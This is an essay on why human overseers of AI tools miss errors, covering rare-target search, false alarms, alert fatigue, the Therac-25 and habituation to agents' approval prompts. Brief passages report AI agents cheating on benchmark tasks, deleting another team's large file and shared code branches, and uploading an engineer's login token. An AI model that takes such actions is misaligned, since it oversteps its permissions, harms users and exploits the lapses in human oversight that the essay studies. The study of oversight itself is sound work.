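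Short interruptions also help more than depletion would suggest. In a 1958 experiment by Jenkins, a 30-second interruption every five minutes greatly reduced the decline. That seems a short time to restore depleted attention, but it could easily refocus a wandering mind. The stricter criterion is the best supported of the three explanations. Mind-wandering may explain part of the apparent loss of sensitivity, but probably not all of it.

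### Why rare targets are missed from the start

Even without a long watch, people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which is called the prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had volunteers search cluttered pictures for tools, and each picture stayed on the screen until they answered. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in a hundred did.

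Wolfe and Van Wert (2010), in *Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search*, found that when targets are rare, people need more evidence before calling an object a target and give up sooner on a picture in which they have found nothing. Their sensitivity does not change. Eye-tracking studies support the finding that people give up sooner. According to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, people look at fewer of the objects in each image when targets are rarer.

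*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people needed much stronger evidence before reporting one (a standardised difference of 1.80, which is very large), but their ability to tell targets from non-targets did not reliably change. The effect was no smaller in professionals than in novices. The true effect may be smaller than reported, because small studies tended to report the largest shifts and more than half of the eligible comparisons lacked usable data. Few of the studies tested targets rarer than 1%.

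Some of these misses are hasty key presses. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) found that people who could correct their last answer often did so, and then missed few rare targets. But haste can't explain all of them. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempted remedies, including forcing people to answer more slowly and having them search in pairs. The only one that improved detection was bursts of frequent targets with feedback, which also raised false alarms.

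The best evidence from professionals at work comes from *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013). Over nine months, the researchers added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work, slowly enough that only about 1% of all the scans showed cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read all 100 scans in one sitting, knowing it was a study, and missed 12%. Of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, seven were obvious enough for all six to find.

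The clinic and the study session differed in more than prevalence. Evans and colleagues argue that low motivation is unlikely to explain the extra misses in the clinic, because radiologists should have been more motivated when they thought the patients were real. That is fair, but false alarms also had worse consequences in the clinic. No healthy woman would be called back for more tests because of the study session, so the radiologists were freer to flag anything doubtful. This may explain some of the difference in misses.

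Feedback makes the effect stronger. Caruso and colleagues found larger shifts when people learned after every answer whether they were right, perhaps because they kept hearing that "nothing there" was correct. Users of AI tools often never find out whether they were right, which might protect them a little. But a coding agent that runs tests after every change gives its user similar repeated reassurance.

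### When several reviewers miss the same error

Asking more people to look may not help. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) studied people who sort images of blood cells, the kind of work that produces training data for medical AI. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, and students had been told so, they still missed an average of 51% of the cancerous cells. Majority votes among seven students did even worse.

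When most reviewers miss an error, a majority vote misses it even more often than a single reviewer would. If each of seven reviewers has a 40% chance of spotting an error, and their chances are independent, a majority will spot it only 29% of the time. If a single objection were enough to stop the work, they would catch 97% of such errors, but would also stop much more good work. In practice they would catch fewer, because people who see the same rare errors tend to miss the same ones.

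In a second experiment, 290 people labelled cells on a crowdsourcing platform. Cancerous cells always made up 20% of the unlabelled images, but either 20% or 50% of the images that came with feedback. People who got the 50% feedback missed fewer cancerous cells and raised more false alarms. They seem to have set their threshold for calling a cell cancerous by how common cancerous cells were in the images with feedback.

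### A worked example

Suppose a woman reviews an AI tool's answers and finds some more suspicious than others. On a scale of suspicion, correct answers average 0 and wrong ones average 2, and both are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Her sensitivity is therefore 2.

If half of the answers are wrong, a user might investigate any answer with a suspicion score above 0.8. She then misses 11.5% of the wrong answers and flags 21.2% of the correct ones. When wrong answers become rare, she might raise her threshold to 1.5. She can still distinguish wrong answers from correct ones just as well, but she now misses 30.9% of the wrong answers and flags 6.7% of the correct ones.

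Evans and colleagues found a similar rise in misses, but their radiologists' false alarms fell less, from 27% to 20%, and that drop was not statistically significant. A stricter criterion therefore does not fit their results perfectly.

The higher threshold may still be sensible. If ten answers in a thousand are wrong, the reviewer misses about three of them at the higher threshold and one at the lower. But the lower threshold also gives her 144 more false alarms. If each takes five minutes to investigate, she would spend 12 hours on them to catch two more errors. That would be worthwhile if the answers are drug doses, but not if they are restaurant suggestions.

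### Better tools and rarer errors

As a tool improves, its reviewer becomes more likely to miss each remaining error. The reviewer may still miss fewer errors in total, because the number missed is the number of errors multiplied by the share missed. That total rises only if the share missed grows by a larger factor than the number of errors shrinks. The table continues the example, starting from 1,000 answers.

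| Change | Wrong answers | Share missed | Wrong answers missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (1% wrong, threshold 1.5) | 10 | 31% | 3.1 |
| Errors become ten times rarer and the threshold rises to 2 | 1 | 50% | 0.5 |
| The same, but people use the tool ten times as much | 10 | 50% | 5.0 |
| Errors halve, but those left are subtler (sensitivity 1, threshold 1.5) | 5 | 69% | 3.5 |

If nothing else changes, a large improvement in the tool nearly always reduces the number of errors that get past the reviewer, even though she now needs stronger evidence before she flags an answer. She already misses 31% of wrong answers, so that share can only about triple. If errors become more than about three times rarer, fewer must get past her. This benefit can be lost if people use the tool far more, or if developers fix the obvious errors first, because the remaining ones look more like correct work.

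Very rare errors may be an exception. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches in a mobile game about airport screening. Players found 92% of the forbidden items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. If those rates held at exactly 1% and 0.15%, players would miss the more common item 0.8 times per thousand bags and the rarer one 1.1 times. But the detection rates are averages over many items, some of which may be harder to see, so this is only a hint that total misses could rise as items become rarer.

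How rare errors are varies widely between models. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. In one case, an agent asked to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using. Faisal reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026) that the share of runs with cheating ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

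At those rates, someone checking every run would find cheating in most of the second model's runs but in only about one in 125 of the first model's. The rates come from test scenarios, not everyday use. Each is also an average over 25 scenarios, so 0.8% could mean that a model cheats in 20% of runs in one scenario and never in the others. A user whose work resembled that scenario would encounter cheating much more often than the average suggests.

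### From clocks and X-rays to text and code

In most vigilance experiments, the signal disappears if the person doesn't catch it. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that a medical image stays until the reader chooses to move on. Text and code stay too, so reviewing a finished draft is more like reading an X-ray, and the prevalence effect seems more relevant than the vigilance decrement. Watching an agent's actions scroll past is closer to watching Mackworth's clock. Many reviews of AI output take only a few minutes, which leaves little time for a vigilance decrement, but someone who approves AI drafts for a whole shift could well experience one.

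AHRQ uses "vigilance decrement" to describe clinicians becoming less watchful because an AI model rarely errs. It is worth separating the effect of time spent monitoring from the effect of rare errors. A break may help a clinician who has been reading drafts for an hour, but errors will be just as rare when she returns.

Errors in text and code also have no typical appearance. A baggage screener knows roughly what a gun looks like, but a programmer may have to work out what a function does before she can see that it is wrong. Sensitivity may therefore matter more in checking text and code than in the laboratory. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, one task in three contained a silent defect, so rarity can hardly explain why participants left most of these defects unfixed.

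In an experiment by Biro and colleagues (2025), physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted errors, whether the draft stated something false or left something out. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites this result as a rough comparison for AI models that check clinical notes. The experiment shows that professionals can miss most errors in AI-written text, but it too leaves open whether they would have caught more if errors had been more common.

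Testing whether reviewers miss more errors when errors are rare would mean planting the same errors at a high rate for some reviewers and a low rate for others. The low rate would make the test slow, because at 1% each reviewer has to read about a hundred drafts to meet a single error. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most experiments on overseeing AI use artificial checking tasks and indirect measures, so there is little evidence about how people review real work. Some companies could collect their own evidence. In American Banker's *Another potential AI problem*, a consultant advises banks to slip known errors into AI output and record how many their reviewers catch.

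A reviewer who often finds errors may still miss the rare kinds. In *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search*, people who looked for two features at once missed the rarer one more often and were slower to spot it. Similarly, an editor who corrects clumsy phrasing in every AI draft may still overlook the one citation in two hundred that the tool invented.

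## How frequent failures and false alarms teach people to dismiss warnings

Frequent failures keep a tool's user alert to some extent, as May and colleagues found in 1993. But people often learn of failures through warnings or error messages, and if most of these turn out not to matter, they learn to clear them and carry on.

### The Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled machine that treated cancer with beams of electrons or X-rays. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs how it injured patients in six known accidents between June 1985 and January 1987. All six involved massive overdoses, and some were fatal.

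The machine stopped often. A serious fault required a complete reset, but after a lesser one the machine only paused, and the operator could press "P" to proceed, up to five times before a reset was necessary. According to *The Operator Interface*, a sidebar to the article, some error messages consisted only of the word "malfunction" and a number from 1 to 64, which the operator's manual did not explain. A therapist at one clinic reported an average of 40 malfunctions on some days. An operator involved in an overdose testified that she had become insensitive to these messages, most of which had nothing to do with patient safety. She had also been taught in training that the machine had "so many safety mechanisms" that an overdose was virtually impossible.

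On 21 March 1986, an operator in Tyler, Texas, prepared to give a man a 180-rad dose of electron radiation. She noticed that she had typed "x" for X-ray instead of "e", corrected it, pressed Return several times to keep the other settings, and turned on the beam. The machine paused and showed "Malfunction 54". According to the display, it had delivered only 6 of the 202 units she had requested. She pressed "P" at once, as she normally did after a pause.

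The patient had felt something like an electric shock in his back and was getting up to find help when the beam came on again. The operator could not see or hear him, because the video monitor was unplugged and the audio monitor was broken. Later simulations suggested he had received 16,500 to 25,000 rads, and he died five months after the accident.

A software fault, not pressing "P", caused the first overdose. If an operator corrected the mode quickly, one part of the program could keep the old setting while another used the new one, and nothing checked that the two matched. An operator who took every message seriously could have avoided sending a second beam, but not the first. Three weeks later, the same operator triggered the same fault with another patient. This time the intercom worked, and she ran into the room when the machine stopped, but that patient also died.

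She would also have learned little from the message. "Malfunction 54" meant that the dose was either too high or too low, and the display indicated that it was too low. Her habit may have led her to press "P" sooner, but a more careful operator with the same information could have pressed it too.

Operators had complained that entering a treatment plan took too long, so the manufacturer let them copy settings by pressing Return. This shortcut played a part in several of the accidents.

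### Why most warnings about rare harms are false

Better messages would have helped the Therac-25's operators, but even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when harm is rare. Suppose that 1 in 200 of an agent's actions would do harm. A warning appears for 90% of the harmful actions and also for 10% of the safe ones. Over 2,000 actions, the results would be:

| | Harmful actions | Safe actions | Total |
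|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 9 | 199 | 208 |
| No warning | 1 | 1,791 | 1,792 |
| Total | 10 | 1,990 | 2,000 |

Only 9 of the 208 warnings, or about 4%, are true. Researchers call this share the *positive predictive value*.

Even if the detector caught all ten harmful actions, the share of warnings that are true would still be under 5%. Most of the warnings come from the large number of safe actions, so the designer has to reduce false alarms. For half of the warnings to be true, the detector could flag only about 1 in 220 safe actions.

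The warnings in this example are still useful. An action with a warning is almost nine times as likely to be harmful as the average action, and a user who checks all 208 warnings will find nine of the ten harmful actions with about a tenth of the work of checking every action. But she will see about 22 false alarms for each correct warning, and she may stop checking before she finds a harmful action.

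### How people respond to unreliable alarms

People who experience many false alarms tend to respond slowly to later alarms or ignore them. Breznitz wrote about this *cry-wolf effect* in 1984. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, measured it in 138 students who had to respond to alarms while doing a demanding task. Either 25%, 50% or 75% of the alarms were true. About 90% of the students responded to roughly the share of alarms they expected to be true, which is called *probability matching*. The other 10% responded to nearly all alarms or nearly none.

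Probability matching is a poor strategy for someone who cannot tell true alarms from false ones. If 75% of alarms are true, she will be right 75% of the time by responding to all of them, but only 62.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25) by responding to a random 75%. By the same reasoning, she should ignore every alarm if only 25% are true.

That reasoning treats both kinds of error as equally bad, which they seldom are. In the agent example, where about 4% of warnings are true, ignoring them all makes sense only if a harmful action is less than about 22 times as bad as responding to a false alarm, and deleting a customer database is far worse than that.

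People can often check for themselves whether an alarm is true. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, tested how much this matters in four experiments with 256 people. Participants ran a simulated chemical plant, doing arithmetic to order supplies while an alarm flagged containers that might be faulty. Depending on the group, between 10% and 90% of the alarms were true.

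In the first experiment, people could not check whether an alarm was true. When 90% of the alarms were false, people eventually responded to only about 16% of them. Of the 35 people whose alarms were true at most half the time, 16 ignored more than 90% of the alarms.

In the second experiment, people could inspect a container, which took about eight seconds, and the cry-wolf effect almost disappeared. Even when 90% of the alarms were false, people checked most of them, and nobody ignored more than nine in ten. As a result, they made more correct decisions about alarms that were usually false (98%) than about alarms that were usually true (87%), which they often accepted without checking. Checking also meant that they completed fewer supply orders than people in the first experiment.

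Raising the checking time to about 14 seconds had only a small effect. Adding a third task had a larger effect, and people again ignored most alarms when 90% of them were false. So people seem to dismiss unreliable alarms mainly when they cannot check them or are too busy to. The developer who answers email while her agent works can usually check a prompt, but the email keeps her busy. The participants were students playing for small bonuses over less than an hour, so they may have been more patient with false alarms than she would be after several months.

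### False alarms compared with misses

Making a detector less sensitive usually reduces false alarms, but it also causes the detector to miss more real problems. Which error does more damage depends partly on how each one changes people's behaviour. In *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, Meyer distinguished between *compliance*, which is acting on a warning, and *reliance*, which is relaxing when there is none. A driver who brakes when her car beeps is complying, and one who reverses without looking because the car is silent is relying. One would expect false alarms to reduce compliance and misses to reduce reliance.

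Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, had 32 students keep a moving target centred with a joystick while watching a hard-to-read gauge. The students pressed a key when the gauge's value left a safe range, which happened in half of the trials. Some students had an aid that announced these failures. The two unreliable aids were each right in 60% of trials, but one's errors were all false alarms and the other's were all misses.

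| Aid | Failures announced | False alarms in 40 normal trials | Sensitivity to failures (d′) | Average response time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | None | 3.03 | 0.82 seconds |
| Always right | 40 of 40 | 0 | 3.20 | 0.42 seconds |
| Prone to misses | 8 of 40 | 0 | 2.61 | 0.88 seconds |
| Prone to false alarms | 40 of 40 | 32 | 2.04 | 1.91 seconds |

Students using an aid that gave false alarms were worse at detecting failures than students with no aid. Even when the alarm was correct, they took 1.69 seconds to respond, compared with 0.37 seconds for students whose aid tended to miss failures. They seem to have read the gauge before responding.

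The false alarms also reduced reliance. This aid never missed a failure, so the students could have ignored the gauge whenever the aid was silent. Yet they tracked the target worse then than students with the perfect aid did, which suggests they were still watching the gauge. Dixon and colleagues suggest that people notice a false alarm at once but may never discover a miss, so false alarms could make them distrust the whole system.

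Misses may do the most damage when they are too rare for people to expect them. The experimenters told the students which kind of error to expect, and the aid prone to misses failed so often that the students had to watch the gauge. They went along with only 5% of its misses. Skitka's aid rarely missed an event, and students overlooked about 40% of the events it did miss. Manzey and colleagues found no clear sign that false alarms reduced reliance, so that part of the result remains in dispute.

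### Whether aid below 70% reliability is worse than none

In 2007, Wickens and Dixon estimated that an automated aid has to be right about 70% of the time before it helps. Below that, people would tend to do better without it. According to *Separation Management*, a 2012 report for the US Federal Aviation Administration by Rein, Masalonis and colleagues, Wickens and Dixon scored 35 comparisons from 16 studies by whether the aid had significantly helped, significantly harmed or made no significant difference. They then fitted a line relating the scores to the aid's reliability. The line crossed zero at 70%, with a 95% confidence interval from 63% to 77%.

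Rein and colleagues repeated the analysis with 34 comparisons from 12 studies, this time using the size of each effect. Their line crossed zero at 65%, but the confidence interval ran from 39% to 72%. Only two of the 12 studies found any harm from the aid, and without them there would be no crossing point to estimate. Both came from the same research group and used similar tasks, and one was the experiment by Dixon and colleagues.

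The figure is also easy to misapply to warnings, because it counts every case in which the aid correctly gave no warning. The detector in the earlier example classifies 90% of actions correctly, although 96% of its warnings are false. A detector that never gave a warning would be correct for 99.5% of actions. Rein and colleagues met this problem with software that predicts when aircraft will come too close together. The software passed the 65% mark if they counted all the aircraft pairs it had correctly not flagged, and failed if they counted none of them. They found no reliable relation between the share of warnings that were true and the benefit of an aid.

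Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, note that people may keep depending on an aid that falls below the estimated 70% threshold, even when they would do better to ignore it. The estimate is a reason to test a mediocre aid against no aid, but it is too uncertain to use as a minimum standard for AI tools.

### Evidence against the cry-wolf effect

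Although air traffic controllers get many false alarms, one study found no sign that this led them to dismiss true ones. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, examined radar data around 497 alerts at five US facilities. The alerts warned that two aircraft were about to come too close, and 47% were false. Controllers at facilities with more false alerts were no slower to respond to true ones and no more likely to leave them unanswered. Aircraft did not lose safe separation more often at those facilities either.

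The journal version, *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system* (2009), covers 495 of these alerts and reports that between 28% and 58% were false, depending on the facility. Controllers at facilities with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but there was no evidence that the unanswered alerts were true. Controllers had often changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded.

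This fits the experiments in which people could check an alarm. Controllers watch the same aircraft as the alerting software, so they can judge most alerts by looking at the screen. Their alerts were also true about half the time, compared with 4% in the example. An agent's user, however, often learns of an action only when the prompt appears, and has to work out its effect from a line of code.

The controllers' behaviour also shows why an unanswered alert is weak evidence of inattention. In *Human factors analysis of safety alerts in air traffic control* (Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai, 2007), most alerts got no response. Many were so brief that the controller must have already dealt with the problem or it must have resolved itself. Allendoerfer and colleagues still thought so many needless alerts might make controllers less sensitive to alerts.

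Designers can make the problem worse by using one signal for several purposes. *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms* (2024), a study of air traffic control in West Africa, warns that if a frequent false alert sounds the same as other alarms, controllers may come to disregard those too. Similarly, if an AI agent uses the same kind of box to ask for approval to list a folder and to delete one, users may stop paying attention to either request.

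### Alerts that doctors override

Medical software warns doctors about drug interactions and allergies, and reminds them about tests and vaccines. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) cites earlier research that found clinicians override between 49% and 96% of such alerts. The 2017 study covered 112 doctors and nurse practitioners at a network of health centres in and around New York City, who received about 1.27 million reminders and 326,000 drug alerts in three and a half years. The typical clinician accepted 19% of the reminders, and clinicians overall accepted fewer than 1% of the drug alerts.

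Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a given reminder for each additional reminder they received per patient visit. About a quarter of the reminders and a third of the drug alerts were repeats, which the same clinician had already received for the same patient that year. Acceptance of reminders fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point increase in the share that were repeats. The number of patients a clinician saw made no difference to acceptance.

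A repeated alert may be accurate but tell the doctor nothing new, for example when it warns about two drugs that a patient has safely taken together for years. When clinicians overrode a drug alert the first time, they overrode 99.9% of its repeats. They may have stopped reading it, or they may have remembered a decision that was still right. Ancker and colleagues could not tell which overrides were mistakes. Acceptance of six newly introduced reminders did not generally decline over the following months, so exposure alone does not seem to explain the low acceptance rates.

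The study was observational, so something else about the clinicians who received more alerts could explain the difference. The researchers adjusted only roughly for how many illnesses the patients had. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* describes a British study with a similar pattern, in which nurses who received more than 20 alerts a shift overrode more of them than nurses who received fewer than 10. That study relied partly on the nurses' own reports.

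Removing useless alerts can lower the override rate without making people pay more attention to the alerts that remain. Ancker and colleagues cite a hospital where pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after the hospital dropped irrelevant alerts. If the pharmacists had overridden 93 of every 100 alerts, and the hospital removed 50 that they always overrode, they would override 43 of the remaining 50, or 86%, without reading any alert more carefully. The change would still save them time. To find out whether it also improved their attention, the hospital would have to compare how they handled the remaining alerts before and after the change.

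### Giving up on a useful tool

Some people respond to frequent failures by turning the tool off. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a review of sensors that track patients' heart rate, breathing and similar signs, found 48 studies of the sensors' alerts, 30 of which reported mainly negative effects, such as interruptions and extra work. In some cases, staff worn out by earlier experience with the alarms disabled or avoided them. Disabling an alarm stops its true warnings as well as its false ones.

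People can stop relying on a warning system without switching it off. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, one participant said of the hospital's ineffective alerts that "we don't rely on those alerts, so there's no fatigue involved". A survey that asked only about fatigue would not reveal the problem at this hospital.

Whether giving up on a tool is a mistake depends on how much time its failures waste. Suppose a task takes 30 minutes by hand, and trying an AI tool and checking its work takes 10. If the tool succeeds 60% of the time and the user does the task herself when it fails, the task takes her 22 minutes on average (10 + 0.4 × 30). The tool saves time as long as it succeeds more than a third of the time. But about one user in sixteen will see it fail on all of their first three tasks, and may reasonably conclude it is useless.

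Someone who gives up at that point gets no new evidence about the tool, so she can't discover that she was unlucky or that a later version is better. A person who trusts a tool too much, by contrast, will eventually run into some of its errors. The calculation does assume that her ten-minute check finds every failure. If the tool often leaves defects that the check misses, giving up may be the right choice for work where they would do serious harm.

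AI agents make this harder to judge because they often fail in view of the user and then recover. A coding agent may run a command, get an error, and fix the problem on its next attempt. A user who sees this all day could come to assume that the agent will fix every error and overlook one that it doesn't, or could decide that the agent is incompetent even though its finished work is good. Sidekick avoids some of this by changing colour only after several failures in a row, so the user sees fewer alarms about errors that the agent is about to fix.

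## Why people approve repeated prompts without reading them

People can stop reading a prompt that has never misled them. Suppose a banking app asks customers to check the account number before every payment. The request always makes sense because one wrong digit could send the money to a stranger. But a customer who has made forty payments without a mistake may press "Confirm" without looking at the number.

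People stop reading repeated prompts through habituation, which differs from the distrust that false alarms cause. People who ignore a smoke alarm because it goes off whenever they make toast have learned that it is unreliable, and they should respond again to a more accurate one. Habituation needs only repetition, so making a prompt more accurate may not help. An AI agent's approval prompts encourage both reactions, because most concern harmless actions and nearly all look alike.

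### How attention to a warning fades

*Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) explains habituation as a simple form of learning that can happen without awareness. When someone first sees a warning, her brain stores a model of it. She pays less attention to later warnings that match the model and relies on her memory instead. Her response partly recovers if she doesn't see the warning for a while, because the model fades, or if the warning changes so that it no longer matches.

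An earlier brain-imaging study, *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues, 2015), found that activity in the brain's visual areas fell sharply the second time people saw a warning and kept falling with further viewings.

Vance and colleagues followed 15 people through a working week. Each day, they lay in a brain scanner and looked at 260 pictures of warnings and ordinary software for three seconds each. Twenty of the warnings appeared four times a day and always looked the same. Another twenty looked different each time, for example by turning red or jiggling. An eye tracker counted how often people's eyes paused on each picture.

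Participants' eyes paused on a warning an average of 9.1 times on the first day and 7.35 times on the fifth. Within a day, the count fell by about a quarter of a pause with each showing. About 0.37 of a pause came back overnight, roughly half of the drop over three repeats. In the brain scans, the response recovered overnight until the fourth day but not on the fifth. Attention fell more slowly for the warnings that changed. Tiredness probably doesn't explain the decline, because the researchers compared the repeated pictures with new ones added each day.

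The participants missed nothing by only glancing at the unchanging warnings, because the words were the same every time. Glancing becomes risky when the words change but the box around them doesn't. Vance and colleagues describe a 2013 experiment by Bravo-Lillo and others in which people saw the same dialog many times in quick succession before its message changed. Only 14% noticed the change immediately.

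### Three weeks of warnings

The second experiment by Vance and colleagues measured what people decided. Each weekday for three weeks, 102 students visited an online app store, where they had to install three of ten apps on their own phones and rank them. Before each installation, the store listed the permissions the app requested. The researchers told the students not to install any app that requested any of four permissions, such as deleting their photos or charging purchases to their credit card. Students had to pass a quiz on these forbidden permissions before they started, and they might lose their course credit if they reviewed too many apps that requested them.

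The students saw fewer than five warnings a day, and just over a third of the warnings listed a forbidden permission. At first they rejected 87% of the risky apps. After three weeks, students whose warning always looked the same rejected 55%, while those whose warning kept changing appearance rejected 76%.

Rejections declined too gradually to notice from one warning to the next. In the researchers' statistical model, each additional unchanging warning lowered the odds of a rejection by about 2.7%. Over the roughly 71 warnings a typical student saw, the odds fell from about 8 to 1 to little better than even. After a break of at least a day, the odds were about twice as high, although this estimate is imprecise.

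Habituation may not be the only cause of the decline. The researchers had checked that the apps were safe, so a student who installed a risky-looking one saw no harm come of it and may have concluded that the warnings were false. Rejecting an app also meant finding another. But both groups had these reasons to become careless, so the reasons can't easily explain the 21-point gap. At least part of the decline seems to come from the warning's unchanging appearance.

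### Prompts that resemble other prompts

Habituation to one message can weaken the response to another that looks like it. *The Fog of Warnings* (Vance, Eargle and colleagues, 2019) describes an online experiment in which people frequently saw a notification unrelated to security, then a single security warning. They paid less attention to the warning and were less likely to heed it, and the effect depended on how closely the two messages resembled each other. The researchers attribute this to habituation rather than tiredness. A later paper with the same main title adds that the effect can occur even if a person can consciously tell warnings and notifications apart.

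Consistent design usually makes software easier to use, but if all of an agent's prompts look alike, a user may already be habituated to a deletion prompt the first time she sees one.

*Trained to accept?* (Böhme and Köpsell, 2010) found a similar effect outside the laboratory. The researchers showed 12 versions of a consent dialog to 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. The more a version resembled the licence agreement shown during software installation, the more often users blindly accepted it. Polite wording, and button labels that presented the choice as voluntary, made users less likely to consent. The researchers used response times and whether users opened the online help to separate considered answers from automatic ones.

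Accepting a licence agreement without reading it may be sensible. MeasuringU's *Do Users Read License Agreements?* points out that a person who clicks "Don't Accept" can't use the software, so reading the text would not change what they do. But it is a mistake to do the same with a dialog that offers a real choice, such as an agent's prompt, where a user who refuses a command can usually ask the agent to try something else.

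### When confirming becomes part of the action

The interface designer Jef Raskin, who started Apple's Macintosh project, argued in *The Humane Interface* (2000) that people come to confirm repeated prompts out of habit. Suppose a program asks "Are you sure?" whenever a user deletes a file, and she nearly always is. At first, she decides to delete the file and then decides to confirm. After enough repetitions, she presses Delete and Enter as a single movement, without deciding separately to confirm. If she selected the wrong file, she will probably have confirmed the deletion before she realises.

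Designers add confirmation prompts to make users reconsider an action, but users who see a prompt often are likely to confirm it as a routine step in completing that action. The Therac-25 operator who pressed "P" as soon as the machine paused seems to have had such a routine.

In an appendix, Vance and colleagues distinguish habits like this from habituation, which is an involuntary loss of attention. A habit is a learned sequence of acts that follows a cue automatically. A user can have the habit without the habituation. For example, she may notice that a prompt names an unfamiliar folder and find that she has already pressed Enter.

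Raskin's example of deleting a file fits agents imperfectly. A person who deletes a file starts the action herself, so she has at least thought about the file before the program asks her to confirm. With an agent, the prompt may be the first she hears of the action, and she habitually presses Enter when it appears so that the agent will continue. This habit looks more dangerous than the one Raskin described, because she may never have decided to take the action.

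### Browser warnings that most people heeded

People do not ignore every warning. Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, analysed more than 25 million security warnings that Firefox and Chrome users saw during normal browsing in spring and early summer 2013. Malware warnings appeared when a site might infect the computer, and phishing warnings when it might trick people into giving away passwords. Certificate warnings appeared when the browser could not verify a site's identity, which can mean an attack but often means the site is badly set up. In each case, people could leave or click through to the site.

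| Warning | Firefox users who clicked through | Chrome users who clicked through |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Certificate | 33.0% | 70.2% |

People heeded five of these six warnings most of the time. In earlier laboratory studies, by contrast, most people clicked through certificate warnings. In one of those studies, 46% of the participants said they clicked through because they felt safe in the laboratory or wanted to finish the task.

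These warnings filled the whole page and discouraged people from continuing. The malware and phishing warnings were also nearly always right, so people had little reason to distrust them. Chrome browsers that showed any malware warnings averaged about three over five weeks, and those that showed any phishing warnings averaged about two. Warnings this rare give few people the chance to get used to them. The study is therefore good evidence that people will heed a rare and accurate warning, but it offers little evidence of how they respond to the hundredth prompt of the day.

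Chrome's certificate warnings were more frequent, at nearly four per affected browser, and people's responses to them look more like habituation. The most common type, for a certificate from an issuer the browser didn't trust, made up 56% of them. People clicked through 82% of warnings of this type, compared with 57% of warnings about expired certificates, which were less than a third as common. They also clicked through the most common type faster. Akhawe and Felt think this is consistent with warning fatigue, but they also suggest that an expired certificate may surprise people because the site used to work. Three types of warning are also too few to separate the effect of frequency from that of their other differences.

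Extra clicks did little to stop people. Getting past Firefox's certificate warning took three clicks, and 85% of the people who reached the final dialog confirmed it. Chrome's malware warning took two clicks and Firefox's took one, but more people clicked through Chrome's. Akhawe and Felt suggest that people decide once, when they see the warning, and then make whatever clicks are needed to carry out that decision. This resembles Raskin's argument, but applied to warnings that most people seldom saw.

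Some people did think about the last dialog. About 15% cancelled, and in 21% of cases the user unticked a box that would have made Firefox remember the exception permanently. Akhawe and Felt point out that a person who clicks through may have ignored the warning, or may have understood it and had reason to think the site was safe.

### What a 93% approval rate means

*How we built Claude Code auto mode* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users accept 93% of Claude Code's approval prompts. Anthropic gives the figure while explaining approval fatigue, but the figure alone doesn't show that people aren't paying attention, because careful people would also approve most requests if most requests were safe.

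Two hypothetical developers each get 1,000 prompts, 10 of them for harmful actions. The first reads every prompt and refuses the 10 harmful actions and 60 harmless ones she doesn't want. The second never reads the prompts. He also refuses 70, but only because he has thought of a better instruction and wants to interrupt the agent, so his refusals are unrelated to the actions requested.

| | Reads every prompt | Reads none |
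|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests approved | 930 | about 921 |
| Harmful requests approved | 0 | about 9 |
| Requests refused | 70 | 70 |
| Approval rate | 93% | 93% |

Their overall approval rates are the same, but he approves about 93% of the harmful requests and she approves none. A researcher could tell them apart only with separate approval rates for harmful and harmless requests, which Anthropic doesn't give.

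The approval rate also depends on the agent's settings, just as the hospital pharmacists' override rate depended on how many irrelevant alerts they received. If the first developer tells the agent to stop asking about folder listings, her approval rate falls, even though her decisions on the remaining prompts don't change. Akhawe and Felt describe the same problem in browsers. If someone leaves one suspicious site and visits another nine times despite its warning, her click-through rate is 90% in a browser that warns her every time, but 50% in one that remembers her choice after the first warning.

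Anthropic's internal incident log includes cases in which Claude took actions that a user should have refused. In one, an agent misread an instruction and deleted shared code branches. In another, an agent uploaded an engineer's login token to a computing cluster. Anthropic does not say whether anyone had approved these actions at a prompt, so the incidents don't show how carefully people read prompts.

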